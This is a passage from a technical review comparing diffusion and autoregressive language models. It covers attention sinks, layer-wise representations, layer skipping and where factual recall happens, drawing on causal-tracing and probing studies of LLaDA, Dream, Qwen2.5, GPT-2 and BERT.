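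The diffusion models gained about 19.5 points on average, and the autoregressive models 8.5. Most of the difference is due to LLaDA, which gained 12.5 points more than Dream even though both have floating attention. The gap between these two diffusion models is larger than the gap between the two groups.

Dream and Qwen are the best-matched pair, and adding passages raises Dream's score by only 3.6 points more than Qwen's. Over half of that difference comes from Dream's lower score without passages. With passages, Dream leads by 1.7 points, which its extra training text could easily explain.

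The diffusion models also coped better with irrelevant documents, and their accuracy depended less on the relevant document's position. Their attention followed that document when it moved, while attention in Llama and Qwen stayed concentrated on the start token. This comparison uses attention weights without accounting for the size of the value vectors, so it exaggerates how much information comes from a start token with a tiny value vector. Bidirectional attention could also explain the diffusion models' steadier accuracy, whether or not their sinks move. Dai and colleagues didn't block or pin the floating tokens to see whether the gains from retrieved passages shrank, so they showed only a correlation between floating and those gains.

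### Giving a diffusion model a fixed sink

If moving sinks were useful, fixing them in place should make a model worse. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, added a token that attends only to itself but is visible from every position, during both training and generation. This token gives a bidirectional model roughly the equivalent of LLaMA's first token, which the causal mask restricts to attending to itself while every later token can attend to it.

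They had first checked that the moving sinks have small value vectors, as sinks in next-token models do. The average size of the value vectors was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. They say the sinks move because the models often use masks as sinks, and the set of masks changes at every step.

They then trained smaller diffusion models with and without the extra token. A third version had gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly and so offers another way to switch it off. These are the averages over their eight benchmarks:

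| Diffusion model | Unchanged | Extra sink token | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5B, from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5B, from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the beginning, and adding two or four tokens was no better than adding one. It also worked when its value was set to zero in every layer, so the benefit can't come from information stored in it. Gu and colleagues made a similar change to a next-token model and its loss stayed almost the same, perhaps because the first token already served as a good sink.

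These results are compatible with LLaDA's robustness to blocking. A diffusion model can lose any one sink because it has others, yet still work better with a token reserved as a sink. The results count against the stronger claim that diffusion models hardly need sinks, and against the idea that moving sinks are better than fixed ones, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test retrieved passages.

It is unclear how much a larger model would benefit. The gain for the converted models fell from 5.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model also trained on more than three times as much text, so it may have learned to work without the extra token.

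## How is the work divided among the layers?

An attention head can use a sink to add almost nothing to the residual stream, and a whole layer can contribute very little too. In the first 13 of LLaDA's 32 layers, the residual stream barely changes direction between layers, and LLaDA still works without several of them. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no similar run of layers. Diffusion training may be the reason, but the three models differ in too many other ways to tell. The best evidence that the training objective changes what each layer does comes from much smaller models that researchers trained on the same text in 2019.

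### One network, three objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers, one each on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation. The models had the same size and starting weights and were trained on the same English text, and the results held up with other random starting weights and amounts of text. For translation, they studied only the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

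They first measured how much the vector at a position reveals about the token at that position. They took the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and estimated the mutual information between token *T* and cluster *C*:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

If the 1,000 tokens were equally common and never shared a cluster, the cluster would identify the token and the mutual information would be about 10 bits. If every cluster instead contained four tokens in equal proportion, such as "is", "are", "was" and "were", the mutual information would be about 8 bits.

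| Objective | Attention | Information about the input token, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | causal | falls steadily |
| Masked, 15% | bidirectional | falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | bidirectional | falls much less |

Voita and colleagues call the masked model's two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. In the first, a word's vector gains information about the surrounding words and becomes less specific to the word itself. In the second, the model predicts which word belongs in that position.

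The recovery makes sense because these measurements used text with every word visible, so the masked model's correct output at each position was the word already there. A next-token model has to output the following word instead. When Voita and colleagues gave the masked model random words in place of the correct ones, information about the input fell with depth and information about the output rose, as in the next-token model. Both models replace information about the input with information about the output, but the masked model does so in two stages that are more distinct.

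The masked objective probably causes the recovery, because it requires a prediction at the word's own position. Bidirectional attention can't explain it, since the translation encoder has that too and shows no recovery. The next-token model's steady loss of information about the input is harder to explain. It was also the only model with a causal mask, so either the mask or the objective could be responsible.

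A second measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, scores how closely a linear transformation can match one set of vectors to another. By this measure, changing the objective altered the vectors far more than changing the random starting weights did. The masked and translation models were more like each other than like the next-token model, perhaps because both could attend to the whole sentence. The translation encoder also changed its vectors less and less with depth, while the other two models showed no steady decline.

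In the next-token model, information about grammar changed across the layers in the same way as information about words. Voita and colleagues used grammatical tags that describe what a word combines with on its left and on its right. Information about the left part of the tag built up in the lower layers and then faded, while information about the right part, which depends on words the model can't see yet, increased.

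One difference between the models came from random word replacements in the training text. To measure a word's influence, Voita and colleagues stopped the other positions from attending to it at one layer and measured how much their vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence in every layer of the next-token model and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When they retrained the next-token and translation models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. The masked model had probably learned not to rely too much on a single word that might be wrong. LLaDA's training has no random replacements, so its visible words are always correct, and rare ones might have more influence than in BERT.

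### Grammar before meaning

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers roughly follow the order of steps in older language-processing software. BERT identified parts of speech first, then sentence structure, names, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order held on average, but later layers could revise an early decision about a particular sentence.

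Tenney and colleagues located a task using its expected layer. They trained probes on the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on, and recorded the improvement Δ from adding each layer ℓ. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by those improvements:

$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

The expected layer depends on the test sentences as well as the task. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the experiment in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* and grouped the examples by how many words each one spans. Sentence structure had a lower expected layer than names at every length, but a different mix of lengths could reverse the overall order.

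Suppose the expected layer for sentence structure is 3 in short examples and 6 in long ones, and for names it is 4 and 7. If nine in ten structure examples are long and nine in ten name examples are short, the averages are about 5.7 for structure and 4.3 for names, which reverses their order. Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks from the same BERT model by choosing the mix of lengths for each task.

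Later evidence supports the general order from grammar to meaning more strongly than the exact ranking. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes this order as an emerging consensus about large language models and partially confirms it with a different method.

GPT-style and BERT-style models seem to represent the properties of words in a similar order across their layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested whether probes could predict 58 such properties, mostly human ratings and reaction times. In five models of each type, prediction peaked in earlier layers for properties such as word frequency than for emotional tone or concreteness.

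The types differed more near the output. The last fifth of the layers gave the best result for 0.9% of the combinations of model and property in the GPT-style group, compared with 7.4% in the BERT-style group. This could reflect token reconstruction, which brings back information about the word itself. But the gap depends heavily on how the probes are scored. These percentages use accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and with plain accuracy they become 0.5% and 29.7%. Model size could also account for some of the difference, since the GPT-style models had 14 to 32 billion parameters and the BERT-style models had at most 570 million.

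Comparisons on practical tasks have similar problems. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the best layer for BERT-style models is usually a little past the middle. But the study tested its GPT-style models only on multiple-choice questions, so it couldn't compare the two types across tasks. The best layer also depended on how a text was turned into a single vector. Across the 25 models, it was in the first third of the network in 61% of the runs that averaged the vectors at all positions, but it was usually late in runs that used BERT's special first token.

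*Layer by Layer* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely compared the layers of the two types directly. A layer-by-layer comparison of the Ettin pairs, which Weller and colleagues trained on identical text, would remove the differences in size and data, but no one seems to have published one.

### LLaDA's early plateau

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) extended the question to diffusion models by comparing LLaDA with Qwen2.5 and Dream. They measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each layer. The similarity is 1 if the layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 0 if the new vector is at right angles to the old one.

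In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13, then varied more, with the lowest values in layers 24 to 31. This pattern changed little between denoising steps. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, lower values appeared as early as layers 2 to 6 and recurred throughout the later layers.

Dream's profile followed Qwen2.5's closely. Like LLaDA, Dream has bidirectional attention and a diffusion objective, so adding both to a trained next-token model wasn't enough to produce the plateau. Goel and colleagues conclude that Dream kept the profile of its starting weights. But the profile measures only how much each layer changes the vectors, so Dream's layers may not do the same jobs as Qwen2.5's. Some circuits do move to earlier layers during conversion.

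Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors at neighbouring positions within a layer. In roughly the first half of LLaDA's layers, neighbouring vectors had a similarity above 0.9. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, the vectors changed considerably from one position to the next at every depth, which they call recency bias. They infer that LLaDA represents the text more globally, while the other two models rely mainly on recent words.

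The measurement doesn't support that inference, because it doesn't show where the information in a vector came from. Two neighbouring vectors could be similar because both summarise the whole text, or because all the model's vectors share a large component. Mask tokens could also raise the similarity, since they all start from the same vector, although Dream has mask tokens too and its neighbouring vectors were less similar. Changing a distant word and measuring the effect at each position would test more directly whether a model favours recent text.

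### Skipping layers

A model might work without a layer that hardly changes the residual stream. Goel and colleagues tested this by ranking each model's layers by similarity and skipping the highest-ranked ones, but never two in a row. The residual stream passed through skipped layers unchanged. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K maths problems that each full model solved, then the share of that score it kept when layers were skipped.

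| Model | Layers | Full model | 2 skipped | 4 skipped | 6 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 32 | 79% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 28 | 62% | 82% | 42% | 6% |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 28 | 80% | 91% | 18% | 4% |
| Dream, base | 28 | 74% | 101% | 68% | 22% |

LLaDA is clearly the most robust to skipping layers. With six layers skipped, it kept an average of 92% of its score across two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming tasks. Differences of a few points mean little, because it solved more maths problems with seven layers skipped (82%) than with two (75%).

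Qwen2.5's starting score looks suspiciously low next to Dream's, so the prompt or the answer extraction method may not have suited it. This probably doesn't explain its collapse, because on HumanEval's programming tasks it had the highest starting score of the four, at 65%, and still fell to 29% with four layers skipped.

Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipped layers than Qwen2.5. They compare the base version of Dream, which kept 65% of its average score after four skips, with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, which kept 43%. The instruction-tuned Dream is a fairer comparison, and it kept only 29%. The two versions of Dream differ more from each other than either does from Qwen2.5, so instruction tuning can affect this tolerance at least as much as diffusion training does.

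This also weakens the claim that the diffusion objective causes LLaDA's tolerance. That claim is already hard to establish by comparing off-the-shelf models like LLaDA and Qwen2.5. Earlier work had already found redundant layers in next-token models, and Goel and colleagues cite some of it to support their choice of cosine similarity.

Another possible explanation is that a diffusion model processes the text many times, so a later pass can make up for a poor one. Dream also runs many passes but is still fragile, so repetition alone can't be sufficient, though it may help LLaDA. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept only 68% of its maths score when Goel and colleagues sped it up with a dual cache, which reuses stored keys and values instead of recomputing them at every step.

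### What the early layers still do

A cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves room for a substantial change. Suppose a layer adds a vector at right angles to the residual stream, and let *r* be the length of the addition divided by the length of the stream. The similarity is then

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

At a similarity of 0.95, *r* is 0.33, so the layer has added a vector about a third as long as the one it received. If 13 layers in a row each turned the vector this far in a new direction, the similarity between the first vector and the last would be 0.95¹³, or about 0.51.

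The similarity also depends on the length of the residual stream vector. If that vector were twice as long and the layer added the same update, the similarity would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. LLaMA-style models rescale the stream before each attention and MLP block uses it, so the update could be just as useful to later layers. LLaDA's plateau may therefore reflect large starting vectors as well as small contributions from its layers. Goel and colleagues found that the stream's length grows little over the first 60% to 70% of the layers, but they didn't compare the length of each layer's update across the three models.

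Probes show that useful information builds up during the plateau. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) masked half the words in film reviews and trained a probe at each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In LLaDA, probe accuracy rose from 86.4% at layer 0 to 91.4% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 14, near the end of the plateau. In Dream, it had already reached 95.0% by layer 8, so LLaDA may build up this information more slowly. Causal tracing also links LLaDA's early layers to factual recall, which suggests that these layers do useful work.

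The skipping results are consistent with early layers sharing their work. When the selection rule allowed adjacent layers, LLaDA kept 95% of its maths score with six layers skipped, but only 40% of its maths score and 8% of its HumanEval score with eight skipped. When the eight skipped layers were non-adjacent, it kept 94% and 60%. Perhaps a remaining layer can make up for a missing neighbour, but not for a group of missing layers.

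LLaDA also depends on some layers much more than on others. When Goel and colleagues skipped six layers chosen by similarity, mostly from the first half of the network, the model kept 94% of its maths score and 83% of its HumanEval score. Skipping six layers chosen at random left it with 77% and 36%. High similarity therefore helps identify which individual layers LLaDA can spare, but it doesn't show that those layers do nothing.

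### When the prediction becomes readable

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens at every denoising step and counted how often the top token at an intermediate layer matched the token in the finished text. Matches appeared abruptly about four fifths of the way through both networks, around layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA and layer 22 of 28 in Dream.

The fox prompt gives a similar result. LLaDA's intermediate layers return unrelated fragments until about layer 25, and the answer still forms very late with only one mask to fill, so the number of missing words doesn't seem to be the main reason for the delay.

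Dream could have inherited its late boundary from Qwen2.5, and Zhou and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't test a next-token model. The boundary may therefore be unrelated to the late token reconstruction that Voita and colleagues found in their masked model.

Two smaller diffusion models with 12 layers showed no sharp boundary. They were MDLM, the masked diffusion model of Sahoo and colleagues, and SEDD, which learns the ratios between the probabilities of alternative tokens. At MDLM's last denoising step, the share of matching tokens rose from 21% at the first layer to 55% at the sixth, 77% at the ninth and 87% at the twelfth. Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast with LLaDA and Dream to size, but the small models also differ from those two in architecture and training text.

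MDLM also shows that the lens can be badly misleading. The model receives the noise level as an input and uses it to adjust its final layer. When Zhou and colleagues applied the output matrix without that adjustment, matches never rose above about 8%, even though the information needed for the correct token was present. LLaDA and Dream have no such adjustment, but their sudden boundaries could still mark the layer where the lens can first decode the prediction, rather than the layer where the model computes it.

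When applied to MDLM, the lens returned the correct word at visible positions more than 80% of the time from the sixth layer on. MDLM's loss excludes those positions, so a visible word can evidently remain readable without the kind of training that BERT gets on unchanged words.

The layer where a probe can best read a property also isn't always the best place to change it. Zhou and colleagues steered the sentiment of generated text by adjusting sparse-autoencoder features in three neighbouring layers at a time. They measured the change in the share of texts that a classifier judged positive, in percentage points:

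| Layers adjusted (counting from 0) | MDLM | SEDD |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 74.2 | 38.8 |
| 8–10 | 62.1 | 90.8 |

In MDLM, the probe was most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked better in layers 5 to 7. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an earlier change passing through more layers, which gives it more chance to grow. That can't be the whole explanation, because SEDD has the same number of layers and showed the opposite result.

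MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training text, so the difference in loss is the most likely reason their layers divide the work differently. This suggests that the division can vary even between two diffusion objectives. The comparison is better controlled than the one between LLaDA and Qwen2.5, but it includes only one trained model for each loss.

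## Where does each kind of model look up a fact?

LLaDA's early layers barely change the direction of the residual stream, but the model depends on them to recall facts. Next-token models recall facts in much the same place, the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, such as "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". But those MLPs receive different information in the two kinds of model. In a next-token model, the vector at "Needle" can't contain anything about the words after it, whereas in LLaDA and Dream it seems to include the relation, the part of the prompt that specifies what to recall about the subject (here, "is in downtown"). Bidirectional attention makes this possible, so the diffusion objective may have little to do with the difference.

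### MLPs as key-value memories

An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in between are its neurons. If *k_i* is the row of the first matrix that belongs to neuron *i*, and *v_i* is the matching column of the second, the output for an input vector *h* is

$$m = \sum_i \sigma(k_i^\top h)\, v_i$$

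Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this works like a lookup in a memory. Neuron *i* becomes active when *h* matches its key *k_i*, and it then adds its value *v_i* to the residual stream. A neuron whose key matched "Space Needle" could have a value that makes "Seattle" more probable. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.)

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats all the neurons in a layer as one memory. The key is the whole pattern of neuron activity, *k*, which the second matrix, *W*, maps to a value, *v* (*Wk* ≈ *v*), so no single neuron has to represent a fact. I use "key" in this sense below.

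### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, looks up facts. They tested 1,000 facts that the model predicted correctly. Adding noise to the subject of each fact lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the noise-free hidden states one at a time and found two places where this raised the probability most.

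One site was at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, where attention had the larger effect. This is as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The other site was at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at this token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for restoring only the attention outputs.

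In a further test, the researchers restored the subject's vector at a low layer but held the later MLPs at that position in their damaged state. The restoration then lost its effect. Holding attention in its damaged state made no comparable difference, so the MLPs must compute something the answer depends on.

An earlier subject token sometimes matters more than the last one. For a prompt about who made "Windows Media Player", restoring states at "Windows" brought back the answer, while restoring them at "Player" did not. "Windows" alone points to Microsoft, so the rest of the name may be unnecessary.

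Causal tracing of this kind corrupts only the subject. The relation words keep their original input vectors, so restoring their early states can have little effect, even if those words are important. The method therefore can't show where the model uses the relation, only where information about the subject matters.

### From many attributes to one

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed both subject and relation through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a next-token model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 facts per model, all of which it answered correctly, and concluded that recall has three steps:

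1. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers move the requested attribute from the subject to that position.

The evidence for the first step comes from the logit lens. At the last token of "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at the last subject position were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, with common words excluded. Removing the outputs of ten early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

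To find the order of the other two steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to certain tokens in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

Attention seems to select the answer rather than copy the top-ranked token in the subject's vector. For 68% of GPT-2's facts, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. In these cases, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector.

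The attention heads may also store facts. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. This makes it harder to argue that the MLPs store facts and attention only retrieves them. The figures are approximate because the calculation applies the heads to the original token vectors, whereas in the model they act on vectors that earlier layers have changed.

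### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The best-known account of factual recall in BERT concerns individual neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Damai Dai and colleagues scored BERT's MLP neurons by how much each contributed to predicting a masked answer. Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons for a fact lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. Most of these neurons were in the upper layers.

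Niu and colleagues argue in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) that this account is oversimplified at best. They used the same methods to change a model's grammar, such as whether it puts "this" or "these" before a noun. A neuron that changes an answer may therefore encode a pattern of word use rather than a fact. The criticism also applies to the work on GPT-2, which relies on the same idea that MLP weights store facts.

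BERT's knowledge neurons are higher in the network than GPT-2's early site, but this may not be a real difference between the models. GPT-2 also has a late site near its output, and scoring neurons by their contribution to the output could produce higher scores for those near the output. Researchers would need to apply one method to both models before attributing the difference to masked training.

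### What the causal mask hides from the subject

Compare the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris lies on the river". In a next-token model, the vector at "Paris" is identical in both prompts at every layer. If the subject ends at position *s* in a prompt of *n* tokens, its vector at layer ℓ depends on

$$h_s^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} f_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_s) & \text{with a causal mask} \\ f_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_n) & \text{with bidirectional attention} \end{cases}$$

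The early MLPs at "Paris" therefore can't favour "France" in the first prompt and "Seine" in the second. They can only add information that might be useful for either prompt, which fits the long attribute lists that Geva and colleagues found. The model has to combine the subject and the relation at a later position. In a bidirectional model, "Paris" can attend to "capital" or "river" in the first layer, so its MLPs could retrieve the requested attribute directly.

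This restriction applies only when the relation follows the subject. In "The capital of France is", a next-token model can use "capital" when it computes the vector at "France". Meng and colleagues accounted for the effect of preceding text by averaging the subject's key over 50 short texts placed before the subject.

Geva and colleagues report that information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject did, whichever came first in the prompt. Next-token models may therefore keep the two separate even when the attention mask allows them to be combined earlier. But the experiment blocked attention only from the last position, so it doesn't show whether the subject's vector also contained information about the relation.

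### The same site in LLaDA and Dream

Park and Jo ran causal tracing with noise on LLaMA-3 and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5 and Dream. They started from 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues collected and kept those that each model answered correctly. For the diffusion models, they used eight masks and a single pass.

All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. In LLaDA and Dream, two other methods gave nearly the same ranking of layers as causal tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. One estimated each MLP's influence from gradients, and the other set the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs to zero.

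The causal mask would explain why next-token models look up facts at the last subject token, since that is the first position that can attend to the whole name. But LLaDA uses the same location even though every token in the name can attend to all the others. Dream could have inherited the location from Qwen2.5, but LLaDA was trained from scratch, so the location probably doesn't depend on either the causal mask or next-token prediction.

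The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, however. To compare the models, Park and Jo measured how much of the lost probability came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}$$

If the damage lowers the probability of "France" from 0.6 to 0.1 and restoring a state raises it to 0.35, the recovery is 50%. Recovery tends to be higher for facts that a model is sure of, so Park and Jo also grouped the facts by the model's confidence before any damage. These are the highest average recoveries at the early site for four of their nine groups, in percent:

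| Probability of the answer before damage | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 68 | 20 | 74 | 46 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

In all nine groups, LLaDA's figure was between 18% and 57% of LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was between 41% and 72% of Qwen2.5's. So differences in confidence can't explain the gap. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions.

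That conclusion is plausible, but the attention mask could lower the recovery in LLaDA even if the MLPs store facts in the same way in both kinds of model. First, LLaDA can represent the whole name at each of the name's tokens, so restoring only the last one may bring back a smaller share of the information. Second, the noise spreads from the subject to other positions. After a restoration in LLaMA-3, noise can reach the last subject token only from tokens to its left. In LLaDA, it can also come from the relation words and masks to its right. The groups also match in confidence but not in the facts they contain, because each model answered a different subset correctly.

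Park and Jo found that recall also depended on early layers in three more pairs of models, including LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA and GPT-2 medium with DiffuGPT. The last subject token had the strongest effect in every model except DiffuGPT, where the first subject token did. Converting a model to diffusion can therefore change which subject token matters most, even when recall still depends on the early layers.

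### How the relation gets into the key

Tracing shows where the lookup happens but not what the key contains. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) tested whether the key contains the relation. They masked the subject instead of adding noise to it, then restored the states of the whole subject rather than one token. The table gives the share of the lost probability that this restored in LLaDA, where 1 means full recovery and layers are numbered from 0.

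| Restored at the subject | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

The early MLPs together perform most of the fact lookup, but no single MLP recovered more than about 0.03. This may help explain why LLaDA tolerates the loss of individual early layers. Layer-0 attention was the only single component with a large effect.

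Guo and colleagues then restricted which tokens the subject could attend to in layer 0. When it could attend only to the relation words, recovery was 0.199, or 84% of the layer's effect. When it could attend only to other tokens in the subject, recovery was 0.049, and when it could attend only to the masks, there was no recovery. They conclude that layer 0 writes the wording of the relation into the subject's vector, and that the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 use the combined vector to retrieve the fact.

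The 84% is 0.199 out of 0.238, so attention to the relation words accounts for only about a fifth of the total recovery. The 84% is also imprecise, because the 0.199 has a standard error of 0.044.

The result also has more than one possible explanation. The relation words were visible in the damaged run too, and in layer 0 their value vectors depend only on the words themselves, so restoring attention to them changes only how much weight each relation word gets. Those weights may contain some information about the subject, such as whether it is a person or a city. But the restoration may also help less specifically, by giving the subject's position the information about the relation that it normally has when a word is visible there. The early MLPs could then favour common answers to that type of question.

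The MLP results also don't show that the MLPs need the relation from layer 0. Restoring an MLP's clean output also restores the effects of all its inputs, including earlier attention. In another run with 550 facts, restoring the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8, without any attention outputs, recovered 0.917. Restoring attention as well could therefore add little, although the MLP outputs may already depend on attention.

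### Removing the relation from the key

An experiment on Dream gives more direct evidence that the relation is in the early vector. For each film, Guo and colleagues collected four sentences, one each about the director, composer, screenwriter and producer. They took Dream's vector at the film's name in a question and looked for the sentence whose subject had the most similar vector. When they considered only the sentences about the right film, a random choice would match the question's relation 25% of the time.

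| Change to layer 0 in the question | Correct relation |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3% |
| Remove what the name received from the relation words | 27.1% |
| Remove a random contribution of the same size | 54.4% |

All of these results are for questions about one film. Removing the relation's contribution left the choice of film at 100%. Replacing it with another relation's contribution raised how often Dream's vectors matched that other relation from 15% to 56%. The early vector at a name therefore contains information about the relation, and most of that information comes from layer-0 attention.

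The next few layers partly make up for the removal. When the researchers compared vectors from layer 2, the correct relation still came first 35% of the time, compared with 51% without the removal. Attention in layer 1 or 2 had presumably collected the relation again. Layer 0 may therefore be the first layer, but not the only one, where the subject receives this information.

This experiment measured how similar the vectors were, not whether Dream could still answer the question. If the early lookup depends on the relation, removing the relation from the subject's vector in every early layer should make Dream give wrong answers, such as naming a film's composer when asked for its director.

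### When the object is visible instead

A diffusion model can also fill in a missing subject from a visible object, such as "Paris" from "France" in "… is the capital of France".

When Guo and colleagues repeated the tracing in LLaDA with the subject hidden and the object visible, the subject and object switched roles. Restoring early states at the object recovered over 0.9 of the lost probability. The MLPs in layers 0 to 8 again had a large effect, and layer-0 attention recovered about 0.45.

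Part of this result follows from the design. The researchers damaged only the object, so it was bound to be the most important position in the early layers. The experiment does show that LLaDA uses the same early layers in both directions, but different weights may still store the two directions of a fact. This matters for editing facts and for answering reversed questions.

### From the subject to the mask

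LLaDA seems to keep the retrieved information at the subject for most of the network. Restoring layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.946, but only 0.019 when Guo and colleagues kept the subject's states in layers 18 to 25 damaged. Very little useful information can therefore have reached the mask before layer 18, because damage to the subject's later states would not have affected information already at the mask. The mask became the more important position around layers 25 to 28, where the logit lens also begins to return LLaDA's final prediction.

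In Dream, Guo and colleagues found a similar early site and a second attention peak at the relation words in layers 18 to 23. They interpret the second peak as part of the transfer from the subject to the mask. It could also be due to Dream's one-position shift, which in these prompts makes the model predict the first masked token at the last word of the relation.

### The same place with a different key

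The two studies of diffusion models are compatible. Park and Jo found that the early MLPs at the subject matter in both kinds of model, and Guo and colleagues found that in diffusion models the vectors entering those MLPs also contain the relation. The key for "Paris" at the start of a prompt is the same for every question about Paris in a next-token model, but in LLaDA even two wordings of the same question can produce different keys.

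| | Next-token model, subject first | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Main site of the lookup | early and middle MLPs at the subject | early MLPs at the visible subject or object |
| Contents of the key | subject and any earlier words | subject or object, plus the relation |
| Where subject and relation first combine | last position of the prompt | probably the subject or object, from layer 0 |

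A strong effect of early attention isn't enough to show that a model combines the subject with the relation. Park and Jo found a secondary effect of this kind in both Qwen2.5 and Dream, even though Qwen2.5 can't attend to a relation that comes later. Meng and colleagues had seen the same effect in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They suggested that the attention weights might store facts, or that these models have to assemble a name within a few layers because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

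*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that freezing attention at the last subject token in GPT-J hardly changed the tracing results, so attention there probably helps the model recognise the name rather than retrieve the fact. Recognising the name doesn't seem to be attention's main role in LLaDA, where attention within the name accounted for only 21% of the layer's effect.

Dream must have learned to use relations to the right of the subject during its conversion from Qwen2.5, whose causal mask prevents this. This required changing the mask, but the evidence doesn't show whether it also required the diffusion objective. A next-token model with bidirectional attention over its prompt might learn to do the same.

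It is also unclear whether LLaDA skips the stage at which next-token models collect many attributes. If its early MLPs retrieve only the requested fact, its vector for "Iron Man" should encode fewer unrelated associations than GPT-2's, and the associations it encodes should change with the question.

### Damage by noise or by masks

Some of the differences between the two studies may come from how the researchers corrupted the subject. LLaDA trains on text in which every visible token is correct, so a vector with added noise is unlike any input it has processed. The noise also leaves a trace of the original word. A mask removes the word completely, but LLaDA is trained on masked inputs and can still predict a likely answer for the relation.

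Whether the damage comes from masking or noise can change the measured recovery, even if restoring a state brings the correct answer back to the same probability. Suppose that probability is 0.6 before any damage and 0.4 after the restoration. If masking had lowered it to 0.2, the restoration recovers 50% of the loss. If noise had lowered it to 0.05, the restoration recovers 64%.

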